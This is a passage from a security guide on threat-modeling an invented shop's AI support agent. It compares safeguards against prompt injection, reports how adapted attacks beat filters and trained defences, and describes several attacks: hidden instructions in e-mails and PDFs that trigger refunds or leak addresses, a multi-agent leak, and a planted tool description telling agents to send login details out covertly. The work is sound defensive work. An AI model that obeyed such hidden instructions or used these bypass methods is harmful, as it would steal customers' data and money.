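After ranking its threats, a team has to decide what to do about each one. The lamp shop's team starts with the leaked addresses and the repeated refunds. A developer without security training can make most of these decisions by asking whether each proposed safeguard would still work if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted.

### Six possible decisions

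The options at the top of this table work however the model behaves, while those further down depend increasingly on the model behaving well.

| Decision | Example for the support agent (invented) | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | Switch off saved notes | Nobody switches them back on |
| Narrow it | The refund tool refuses a second refund for the same order | The tool has no bug |
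| Separate reading from acting | One model turns the e-mail into a short form, and another acts on the form | The form leaves no room for instructions |
| Require approval | An employee confirms each refund | The employee checks the original e-mail, not just the model's account of it |
| Detect | A filter holds back suspicious e-mails | The filter recognises an attack it has never seen |
| Accept | The shop does nothing | The agent's model resists, or the shop can bear the loss |

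Narrowing what an agent can do should rank high among safeguards only if ordinary software enforces the limit. If the refund tool blocks refunds above 200 euros, an attacker who controls the model gains nothing by requesting 300. A team that only writes the limit into the model's instructions has in effect accepted the risk.

Detection safeguards differ in how easily an attacker can fool them. A filter has to recognise hostile text, usually with a model of its own, which the text may also fool. An alarm that goes off after ten refunds in an hour only has to count them, so the wording of an e-mail can't prevent it from going off, but by then the shop has already paid ten refunds.

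The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends fixed limits in software over instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions. It calls for more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. It makes an exception to fixed limits for risks that are hard to capture in rules, such as harmful content, which a model may assess better.

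The order shows how much each option relies on the model, not how well it suits the product. An agent that cannot issue refunds is safer but less useful, and the IBM developers' customers wanted the freedom that safeguards took away. A team can start at the top and move down only as far as the product requires.

### Why a filter should not come first

Singapore's ARC framework suggests three safeguards against prompt injection through malicious websites: filtering inputs for attacks, cleaning up web content before it enters the prompt, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages. Khoo and colleagues do not say the list is ranked, and they warn that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. But a developer with time for only one safeguard will probably choose the filter because it is listed first.

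*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows why that is risky. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used fixed or weak attacks.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adapted attacks |
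|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Extra training for the model | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

One of the trained models let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Two of the twelve defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, not to stop prompt injection.

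These attackers also had advantages that someone attacking the lamp shop would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a filter, they could see from its scores how close they had come. Someone who e-mails the shop sees only the reply. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of defense, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

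An attacker with much less information can still get past filters. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker saw only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adapted ones. PIGuard and a third filter also reduced the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed.

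Defences that restrict an agent's actions resisted the adapted attacks better. Progent uses a program to check each tool call against rules. With it, 7.7% of the adapted attacks succeeded, and the agents lost at most 7 percentage points on ordinary tasks. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it asks a model to judge suspicious instructions as well. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, and Ma and colleagues found that adaptation generally helped more when a defence included a learned part. Some of the researchers had a stake in the results because they had helped to develop PIGuard, which did badly, and ROPE, which did well.

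The kind of task also affected how many of the adapted attacks got past PIGuard. The share was 17.3% when the user had specified everything and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on this to-do list". The lamp shop's agent has the second kind of task, since it is supposed to do whatever the customer's e-mail calls for.

Smaller tests gave similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against three defences that had looked strong on fixed tests, though it used a small model and cases chosen for being vulnerable. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on another small model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8%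 to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one such attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

Newer models resist many more attacks without any added defence. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) finds that stronger models also write stronger attacks, and advises against relying on a model's resistance alone.

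A filter may still be worth adding to the lamp shop's agent once other safeguards are in place. If it wrongly held back 1% of 300 legitimate e-mails a day, an employee would have to answer three extra customers.

### Designs that keep outside text away from decisions

Separating reading from acting takes more work than narrowing a tool, but developers can use existing designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all built on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

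| Design | How it works | Use at the lamp shop (invented) | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It chooses "send order status" or "pass to an employee" | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside text | Find the order, write a reply, send it to the customer | Change what the reply says |
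| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer | "Is this PDF a receipt, yes or no?" | Get one PDF misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | The first uses "the order number from the e-mail" without seeing it | Supply a false order number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program before anything reads outside text | The program looks up the order and sends a reply | Change the data that the program handles |
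| Context minimisation | The system deletes the customer's message once it has become a request | The model writes the reply from the order record alone | Influence the request |

Most of these designs assume that the person giving the instruction is honest and that only the documents are suspect. At the lamp shop, the customer's e-mail is both the instruction and the untrusted text, so a plan based on it could already contain the attack. For a similar customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector or context minimisation. The action selector would reject reasonable requests that are not on its list.

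CaMeL is a stricter version of the dual design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a customer a summary of the complaint in a PDF.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the PDF. It writes a short program that opens the file, summarises it and e-mails the summary.
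2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and writes the summary.
3. The program passes the summary along without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where the data came from and whether the company's rules allow the call. A rule might say that a customer's data may go only to that customer.

A hidden instruction in the PDF can corrupt the summary and influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger.

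An agent protected this way completes fewer tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test and used about 2.8 times as much text as an undefended agent, which solved 84%. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss in a test where several agents work together: 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of their five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than filters or extra wording in the prompt.

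Some of these ideas reached commercial tools in 2026. In May, Microsoft added a system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and that the labels follow the content through tool calls. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other products, including a coding assistant. Microsoft believes that most agents in use still rely on a defensive prompt or a homemade allowlist, but it has a product to promote, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

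Some of these defences are easier to add than others. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can sit in front of an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rewrite theirs. They also point out that FIDES treats data as "trusted" if a developer forgets to label it. At the lamp shop, a developer could easily forget that customers write the delivery notes in the shop's own database.

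A small shop may need none of these systems. If most e-mails concern a few kinds of problem, developers can write the steps for each kind themselves and use the model only to sort the e-mails and phrase the replies.

### Human approval wears out

Evidence from agents that write code or manage files suggests that people soon stop reading what they approve. This can make approval a weak safeguard, although it looks like the easiest one to add because it needs only a button and a person.

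*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do; for example, it named a script but did not show its contents. Some cases involved both problems. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval works.

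*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show a bare one-line command. Asking only about actions that seem risky could reduce approval fatigue without giving up security, but no product surveyed did so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. It also cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they had learned when to step in. Nobody watches the lamp shop's agent as it works, so the shop cannot rely on someone interrupting it.

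The shop's employee would see about 30 refund requests a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days. If ten of those were attacks, the employee would review roughly 750 honest requests for every hostile one. Even careful people find it hard to stay alert under those conditions. They can also miss an attack even when they read it closely, because an ordinary-looking e-mail can have stolen data hidden inside, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note.

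IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how long they take. If a check that should take two minutes starts taking ten seconds, the employee has probably stopped opening the payment record. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the agent is making few mistakes. The shop can find out by submitting a few false claims of its own. IMDA also advises blocking an action by default when no reviewer is available, so a refund should wait if the employee is ill.

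Asking for approval less often also helps, and a team can require it only for actions that it cannot undo. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs permission to change them or run commands. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps against honest mistakes. But if a model writes the explanations, an attacker who has misled the model may be able to influence them too.

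### Two threats become tickets

A decision has little effect until it is in the backlog developers work from. A ticket needs a named owner, a safeguard, a test that can fail, and a sentence on the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place). The names and details below are invented.

| | Leaked addresses | Repeated refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden instructions make the agent e-mail many customers' addresses to a stranger | Hidden instructions make the agent pay refunds again and again |
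| Decision | Narrow two tools and remove saved notes | Narrow the refund tool and require approval |
| Safeguard | The program finds the customer from the sender's address and gives the model only that record. Replies go to the address on file, without links or images. E-mails from unknown senders go to an employee. | The tool pays once per order, never more than the customer paid, and only to the original payment method. An employee compares the e-mail with the payment record before any money leaves. |
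| Owner | Ines, who develops the agent | Tomas, who maintains the refund tool in the payments team |
| Test | Bypass the model and ask the search tool for another test customer's record. It must refuse. | Bypass the model and request two refunds for one test order. The tool must refuse the second. Each month, add three false claims to the employee's queue. |
| Residual risk | Someone who has broken into a customer's mailbox can learn about that customer's orders | A customer can claim that an intact lamp is broken and keep up to 200 euros |
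| Accepted by | Product manager | Product manager |
| Review | When the agent gets a new tool | After three months, or when the refund limit changes |

Both tests bypass the model because the safeguards have to work even when the model misbehaves. If the model refused a hostile e-mail, that would be little evidence of how it would handle the next one, or of how its next version would behave. A tool that rejects a request should keep rejecting it until someone changes the tool's code. These tests each check a single safeguard, so they are much narrower than a penetration test of the whole agent.

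The refund tool's new limits also reduce the potential loss. Before, one trick repeated 50 times could cost the shop 10,000 euros. Now an attacker would first have to buy 50 lamps at 200 euros each. The remaining risk is mostly ordinary dishonesty, which shops faced before they had agents.

The residual risk should be specific enough for the product manager to object to it. A rating such as "Prompt injection: low" gives the manager nothing to decide. Suppose the shop later wants to pay claims under 50 euros without approval. These make up 20 of the 30 daily claims and average 25 euros. Skipping the checks would save 40 minutes a day, or 20 euros at an hourly wage of 30 euros. If 4% of these claims were false and the employee would have caught them all, the shop would lose 20 × 25 × 0.04 = 20 euros a day, the same amount it saves. Below 4%, accepting the risk is cheaper than checking.

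### When to hand over to a specialist

For some threats, the team will not be able to write a ticket like these, because nobody on it can name a safeguard that works regardless of what the model does, or can judge what risk would remain. Five conditions suggest that a threat is of this kind.

| Call a specialist if | Reason | The support agent after both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| An action is irreversible or regulated, and its worst case exceeds what the product manager may accept | Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, and developers cannot judge the company's legal duties | No: refunds are small and need approval |
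| The same model must handle untrusted content and private data, and nothing else controls where the data goes | Only the model's good behaviour prevents a leak | No: the model sees one customer's record and can reply only to that customer |
| Several agents work together, or an outside firm's tool handles untrusted content | Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and the team cannot inspect the outside tool | Yes: the PDF converter |
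| Users share the agent's memory | One person's text can affect another person's session weeks later | No: saved notes are off |
| A filter is the only barrier | Attackers can adapt to it | No |

The first condition includes a limit on the amount of harm because almost every useful agent does something irreversible, even if it only sends an e-mail. Without the limit, almost every team would need a specialist.

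The evidence for caution with several agents comes from an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules, and a champion reviewing them one at a time could easily have approved all three. The researchers fixed the problem by passing instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack succeeded in their tests.

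Official guidance helps less with the decision to escalate. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January ministry announcement, calls IMDA's framework the first to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework lists factors that raise the risk, such as sensitive data, irreversible actions, exposure to outside systems and tools from other firms. These overlap with most of the conditions above, but IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds and decide how much residual risk it can tolerate. The tiers it presents are examples from companies.

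Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The drug company MSD distinguishes five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those higher up get a review by the company's system architects. MSD will not enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run.

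Tiers like these are quick to apply, but they can miss how an attacker could use an action that looks harmless. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible and lets the agent handle them alone. But if an attacker uses a reset to get into an account, a second reset won't undo the exposure of anything the attacker has already read. A team that borrows the three questions should also ask who could have written the request.

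ARC instead has a central team check every developer's form, so a specialist sees every agent. It also divides safeguards into those that every team must adopt, those that teams should adopt or adapt, and extra ones for high-risk systems. This approach works for a government or a large company with such a central team. The six national cyber agencies advise keeping to existing security frameworks, which suggests using whatever escalation rules a company already has. The lamp shop may have no such rules, so it needs conditions for calling a specialist that a developer can check alone.

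The shop's one "yes" concerns the PDF converter, which was also the threat whose rank changed most between the two rating methods. The champion can send a specialist the one-page description and both tickets, and ask what malicious code in a converter update could reach and how the shop can cut it off. The specialist should have worked with agents, since someone who knows only web security may recommend a filter. Meanwhile, the shop can turn the converter off and have an employee open the attachments.

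## Letting a language model draft or review the threat model

If a team has no security specialist, its champion can paste the one-page description into a language model and get a threat model within minutes. The result will probably mention prompt injection, which some teams overlook. But it will also look finished, and people who struggle to find threats themselves will find it hard to notice what the model left out.

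### From a design document to a list of threats

Most of these tools follow roughly the same steps, shown here with the lamp shop's agent.

1. The team supplies a design document, a diagram or source code.
2. The tool extracts the components, data flows and trust boundaries, such as the mailbox, the PDF converter and the refund tool.
3. It matches these to known types of threat. For the converter, these might include malicious files and tampered updates.
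4. It writes a scenario for each match, such as "a customer's PDF contains hidden instructions to pay a refund".
5. It proposes safeguards, such as a limit on refunds per order.

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that JP Morgan Chase built for its own threat modelers. A language model uses a diagram to write a long description of the system, a shorter version, a list of key features and a list of components to examine. The user can correct each of these, then gives the model a role, such as cloud security analyst. Further prompts produce the threats, sort them by STRIDE and add safeguards. The prompts include the working methods of the bank's experts, and the bank has not published the prompts in full.

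The third step differs most between tools. Auspex relies on a model and its prompts. ThreatModeler Nexus, a commercial product, combines AI agents with a fixed framework and a catalogue of more than 1,500 threats, according to Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler introduces Nexus to automate threat modeling with AI governance* (2026). A fixed catalogue should list the same threats for the same component every time, but it contains only the threats someone has entered.

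A mistake in the second step affects everything after it. If the lamp shop's design document doesn't mention that customers type their own delivery notes, the tool will probably treat the database as trustworthy. Source code is a better guide to such facts than a design document. Some tools accept either, including one from AWS (2026) that covers all six STRIDE categories. But a team that waits for the code has missed the easiest time to change the design. Help Net Security cites a survey of 250 people in which threat modeling of AI-generated code happened before the code was written only 31% of the time.

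### What companies leave to people

GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* tells employees to start with the company's Threat Model Agent whenever they create or change a threat model. The agent asks the author about the new feature, then drafts a data flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The author confirms each threat before it goes into the document. The agent can also add threats to an existing document or score it against a 22-point checklist. GitLab advises using at least Anthropic's Opus 5 because it says smaller models cover threats noticeably less well, though it gives no figures.

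Two teams then review the draft. First, the team that builds the feature compares the diagram with how the feature works, removes false threats and adds missing ones. GitLab's application security team then reviews the result. GitLab insists that the second review does not replace the first, and describes the agent as support for human judgement.

The lamp shop could copy the first review but has nobody to do the second. In the first review, confirming threats one by one can catch false threats but not missing ones, because those aren't in the table. The team has to think of the missing threats itself, which may be harder after reading a long and plausible list.

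GitLab's agent follows the elaborate PASTA method, which a model makes much cheaper to write up. Somebody still has to read the result.

The travel company TUI shows why large companies want these tools. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, points to an account by TUI and Amazon staff of how TUI uses Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, to scale threat modeling for more than 100 teams. *ThreatForest* (2026) puts a manual session at 90 to 120 minutes. At that length, one session for each of 100 four-person teams would take 600 to 800 person-hours, and a specialist attending them all would spend 150 to 200 hours. Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* and Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* also cite bottlenecks as the reason for building such tools.

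The number of teams that use a system does not measure how carefully they check its drafts, and people still have to do that checking. If 100 teams pass on drafts of 30 threats each and a specialist spends one minute per threat, the checking takes 50 hours. A company that lets its teams skip their own review therefore moves much of the bottleneck to its specialists.

### What the evaluations counted as correct

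Published evaluations use very different standards. Crossman and colleagues asked experts to judge the output. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield for organisations without specialists and compared its threats with expert-written ones. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) extended STRIDE with a category for attacks on agents and showed examples of their tool's output. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared existing tools with novices and experts.

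| Evaluation | What it tested | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossman and colleagues | Auspex with GPT-4-Turbo, on eight banking systems | The expert on that system did not call the threat a false positive | 161 of 246 threats (65%) |
| Grofsky | AegisShield with an OpenAI model, on 15 case studies | Similar meaning to experts' threats; a match to a known attack technique | Significant similarity; 85.4% matched a technique |
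| Bandara and colleagues | ASTRIDE with three small vision models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on diagrams of agents | No fixed standard | More threats after training than before |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Six tools with several models, on two systems that use biometric login | Similarity to threats from novices and experts | Low, and worst for expert-level threats |

The Auspex result is outdated because GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, but the study's design is still instructive. Each of the eight experts had already modeled one of the systems by hand. Their practices varied too much for the researchers to use those earlier threat models as an answer key, so nobody counted the threats that Auspex missed. The false positive ratings were also unclear, because experts rated 16 threats as both realistic and false positives.

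The experts could also correct the STRIDE categories, and seven of the eight changed none. The researchers take this as a good sign, but it could also mean that the experts did not look closely, since people who rate security problems independently usually disagree on something.

Grofsky used software to compare the more than 8,000 threats AegisShield generated with 243 from experts, based on how close the texts were in meaning. This is a loose standard, because "a customer can see another customer's order" is close to "a customer can see an old order", but only the first is a threat. Attackers do use the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, but a generated threat that matches one, such as phishing, may still be irrelevant to a particular system. AegisShield also includes a prompt for DREAD scores, despite that scheme's known faults.

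ASTRIDE is the most relevant to agents but has the weakest evidence. Bandara and colleagues trained its vision models on about 1,200 automatically generated records that paired diagrams with threats. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools afterwards. The training had taught it to report such threats, so the improvement doesn't show that the list of threats it learned was complete. The researchers give no figures for precision or recall. The models' error was up to three times as high on diagrams kept out of training, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones).

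Mollaeefar and colleagues provide the best comparison with people, checking 56 generated threat models against experts' lists of threats. They attribute the differences between tools about equally to the prompts and to the language models' reasoning ability, so a better language model should help but may not make up for a careless prompt. However, experts overlook threats too, and a tool gets no credit for finding a real threat that every expert missed.

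Two narrower tests show how results depend on the model and the answer key. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) asked models to sort known threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. Almost all put eavesdropping only under information disclosure, although an eavesdropper can then impersonate someone or alter data. For another threat, only Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right category with every prompt. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.70 for a tuned model on banking systems, while earlier tools had recall below 0.30. But according to Crossman and colleagues, Microsoft's threat modeling software and a language model produced the answer key, which experts then checked. Training a model on part of such a key makes the rest easier to match.

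Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the low scores are a poor reason to dismiss Opus 5 or newer models. But no published trial shows how such models compare with experts or whether they help novices. ThreatForest, a 2026 tool, found 240 attack steps in its tests, but its developers acknowledge that they did not compare it with any competing system. Shostack + Associates' *Appsec Roundup* (2025) reports that the programmer Matthew Adams introduced TM-Bench in March 2025 as the first benchmark of language models for threat modeling.

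In *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, xvnpw checked one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's threat models item by item. Gemini identified valid assets and data flows and described prompt injection well, but it drew trust boundaries between internal services in an unusual way.

Shostack + Associates' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* is harsher about an answer it attributes to Claude, although the answer came from an article promoting prompts for GPT-5.4. The answer's list of assets mixed things worth protecting with methods of attack, and the post fairly calls it just credible enough to convince a non-expert. The post also objects that the answer began with assets, but so did the method that worked for New York City's defenders. The answer still identified real flaws in the sample code, including passwords stored as plain text.

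### Knowledge gained and discussion lost

The best argument for these tools is that many teams would otherwise do no threat modeling, or do it without knowing what to look for. A chatbot could have told the developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues about prompt injection before they built their e-mail system. Even Shostack + Associates' sceptical *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* accepts that a language model might improve security compared with no threat modeling, or with threat modeling by untrained people.

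The claimed time savings are less convincing for a small team. Crossman and colleagues contrast the minutes Auspex needs with the weeks or months of a manual process, but a lightweight session takes 90 minutes. Auspex produced about 31 threats per system, so a team that spent two minutes on each would need about an hour to review them.

Long output makes this worse. Shostack + Associates taught its first course on threat modeling with language models in 2025. The firm's *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* reports that some participants got more than 50 pages from a chatbot and nobody wanted to review them. One person entered the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some learned to get shorter output by asking for bullet points or supplying examples, so part of the problem is how people write their prompts.

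A draft can also be generic. In a 2025 example on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a model received a link to a security checklist and a one-line requirement that users should be able to add, view and remove items in a list. It could not open the checklist but still rewrote the requirement to say that a "privileged user" should do these things "securely". A developer cannot tell from "securely" what to build, and limiting the feature to privileged users might lock out the people it was for.

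Critics worry even more about losing the conversation between team members. The same post argues that much of the value of threat modeling comes from taking part, because people notice a misplaced trust boundary or find a better design, and documents rarely capture these insights. The lamp shop's team could not have learned from a model about the double refund that a colleague from finance had seen.

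Over-reliance is harder to measure, but the anecdotes are consistent. Besides Shostack's student who praised a diagram without trust boundaries, a participant reviewed a generated threat model and said, "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!" Shostack + Associates' *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun* reports that people enjoyed generating output so much that nobody wanted to stop and evaluate it. Familiarity with chatbots may not prevent over-reliance. Yun observed that everyone in the firm's courses was at least a little confused about language models, including those who used one every day.

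All these stories come from a firm that sells training in the skill it finds missing. Shostack also advises IriusRisk, which makes threat modeling software and has since merged with ThreatModeler, so his interests do not all favor the same conclusion.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure the things the two sides disagree about. They could give teams an agent with known weaknesses and randomly assign each team to work without a model, edit a model's draft, or write its own list before seeing the model's. They would count the serious weaknesses each team found, the false threats it kept and the hours it spent, including review. A month later, they could ask each team factual questions about the agent, such as whose account it uses.

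The critics would be wrong about the harm of skipping the discussion if the teams that edited drafts found more weaknesses and knew the agent just as well. If those teams kept false threats and missed what the draft had missed, there would be more than anecdotal evidence of over-reliance.

Parts of this design exist already. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes judging results against applications with known flaws, which avoids treating an expert's list as the truth. However, a system's design can contain a threat even when its code has no flaw, as when an agent has more authority than it needs. Researchers would also need unpublished applications, since a model may have learned about the published ones in training.

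*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan to randomly assign people to judge a list of threats with or without a language model. This would test whether a model helps people reject false threats, but not whether they notice missing ones.

### The team's list first

Until someone runs such a trial, a cautious team can keep most of the benefit by holding its own session and listing threats before using a model. The champion then gives a model the one-page description but not the team's list, which the model may mostly rephrase if it sees it. The request should ask for at most 20 threats, one line each, with the row of the description that makes each one possible. Running it three times in separate chats shows how much the answer varies.

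The team then discusses only the differences. If eight of the 20 threats are already on its own list, the other 12 take 24 minutes to discuss at two minutes each.

| Threat (invented) | Team's list | Model's list | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a PDF triggers a refund | Yes | Yes | Moves on |
| The service account's password appears in a log | No | Yes | Asks Ines to check the logs |
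| Someone guesses a customer's password | No | Yes | Crosses it out, because customers have no login |
| Finance reopens an order by hand, and the refund tool pays again | Yes | No | Keeps it and adds the missing fact to the description |

Anyone who crosses out a threat should give a reason that a colleague could check. "The model is being paranoid" is not one.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many threats are missing from both lists. Suppose that, after the review, the team's list has 12 real threats, the model's has ten, and six are on both. The model found half of the team's threats. If it also found half of all the real threats, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, since obvious threats tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

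Between sessions, a developer can use a model to question a small change, such as a new tool for the agent. Izar Tarandach, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recommends this back-and-forth and compares the model to a friend who asks awkward questions at the worst time. He also warns against letting a model file threats on autopilot. Keeping the questions small also helps because, in the firm's courses and experiments, results became less reliable as the task grew.

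### When the drafting tool reads a stranger's text

A tool that drafts threat models may be an agent that needs screening too. It reads private designs and, if it works well, produces a list of the company's weaknesses. If it also reads text from outsiders and can send data out, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Outside text can get in through a software library's documentation, a bug report, or sample customer e-mails that a developer adds to the prompt.

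Attackers have started to experiment with this route. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports on an AWS study of decoy systems. In August 2026, someone tried to plant false tool descriptions on a decoy server of the kind agents connect to. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that read them to send login details to an outside server and not show the message to the user. No agent loaded them, and AWS believes the attacker was only testing the technique.

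A subtler attack could keep a library out of the threat model without stealing anything. The attacker would write in the library's documentation that the library is outside the scope of the review, and the tool would then omit it. A team that has already written its own list has some chance of noticing the omission.

For a first draft, the lamp shop can give the model only the one-page description, which its staff wrote, and switch off web access and all tools. If the shop later wants a tool that reads its code and tickets, that tool should only be able to produce a draft for the champion to read. The chat window should not load images from outside addresses, because data escaped that way in EchoLeak.

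## Checking whether the threat model was good enough

The lamp shop's team now has a list of threats, some additions from a language model, and tickets with owners. It still has to answer "Did we do a good job?", and lightweight methods help least with this question. They prompt people to think of threats but don't show which ones are missing, so a session tends to end when time runs out or nobody has another idea. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which presents a threat modeling tool built on a language model, notes that there is also no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

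A team can still check its work in several ways. The quickest takes 15 minutes, and the most expensive is to pay an outsider to attack the agent.

### Looking for empty rows

The champion goes back to the one-page description and lists every capability and every source of untrusted content. Each entry needs at least one threat or a written reason why there is none.

| Entry (invented) | Threat, or reason for none |
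|---|---|
| Search customer records | A customer asks about someone else's order |
| Send e-mail | Hidden instructions make the agent send addresses to a stranger |
| Pay refunds | Hidden instructions trigger repeated refunds |
| Save notes | None: notes are switched off |
| Customers' e-mails | A customer claims that an intact lamp is broken |
| PDF attachments | Hidden text tells the agent to pay |
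| Output of the PDF converter | A malicious update changes the text or copies data |
| Delivery notes in customer records | |

The last row is empty. The team has known since its first meeting that customers write the delivery notes, but nobody recorded a threat based on it. An instruction in those notes would reach the model even if the customer's e-mail looked harmless, and the employee who approves refunds reads the e-mail, not the notes.

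A row with one threat can still lack several others. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) provides a finer grid by separating the route of an attack from its aim. It lists six aims: stealing data, inserting content such as a phishing link, manipulating decisions, stopping the service, compromising systems or tools, and getting around content rules. Pairing each of the shop's four sources of untrusted content with each aim gives 4 × 6 = 24 boxes, which take 12 minutes at half a minute each. Some boxes will rightly stay empty. This check can't find threats from a tool or data source that the description leaves out.

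### Two sessions and an estimate

For the next check, two groups look for threats separately and then compare their lists. This need not take extra time, because a team of six can split into two groups of three for the half-hour it spends looking for threats.

The overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many threats both groups missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who catch some animals, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If most of the second catch is already marked, the population is probably small. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied how well this works when two people look for defects in software.

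Suppose the two groups' lists have the same sizes and overlap as the team's and the model's did earlier: 12 threats, 10 threats and 6 in common. The estimated total is again 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The groups have found 16 of these, so about four are missing. Chapman's version of the formula, meant for small numbers, gives almost the same total: (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4.

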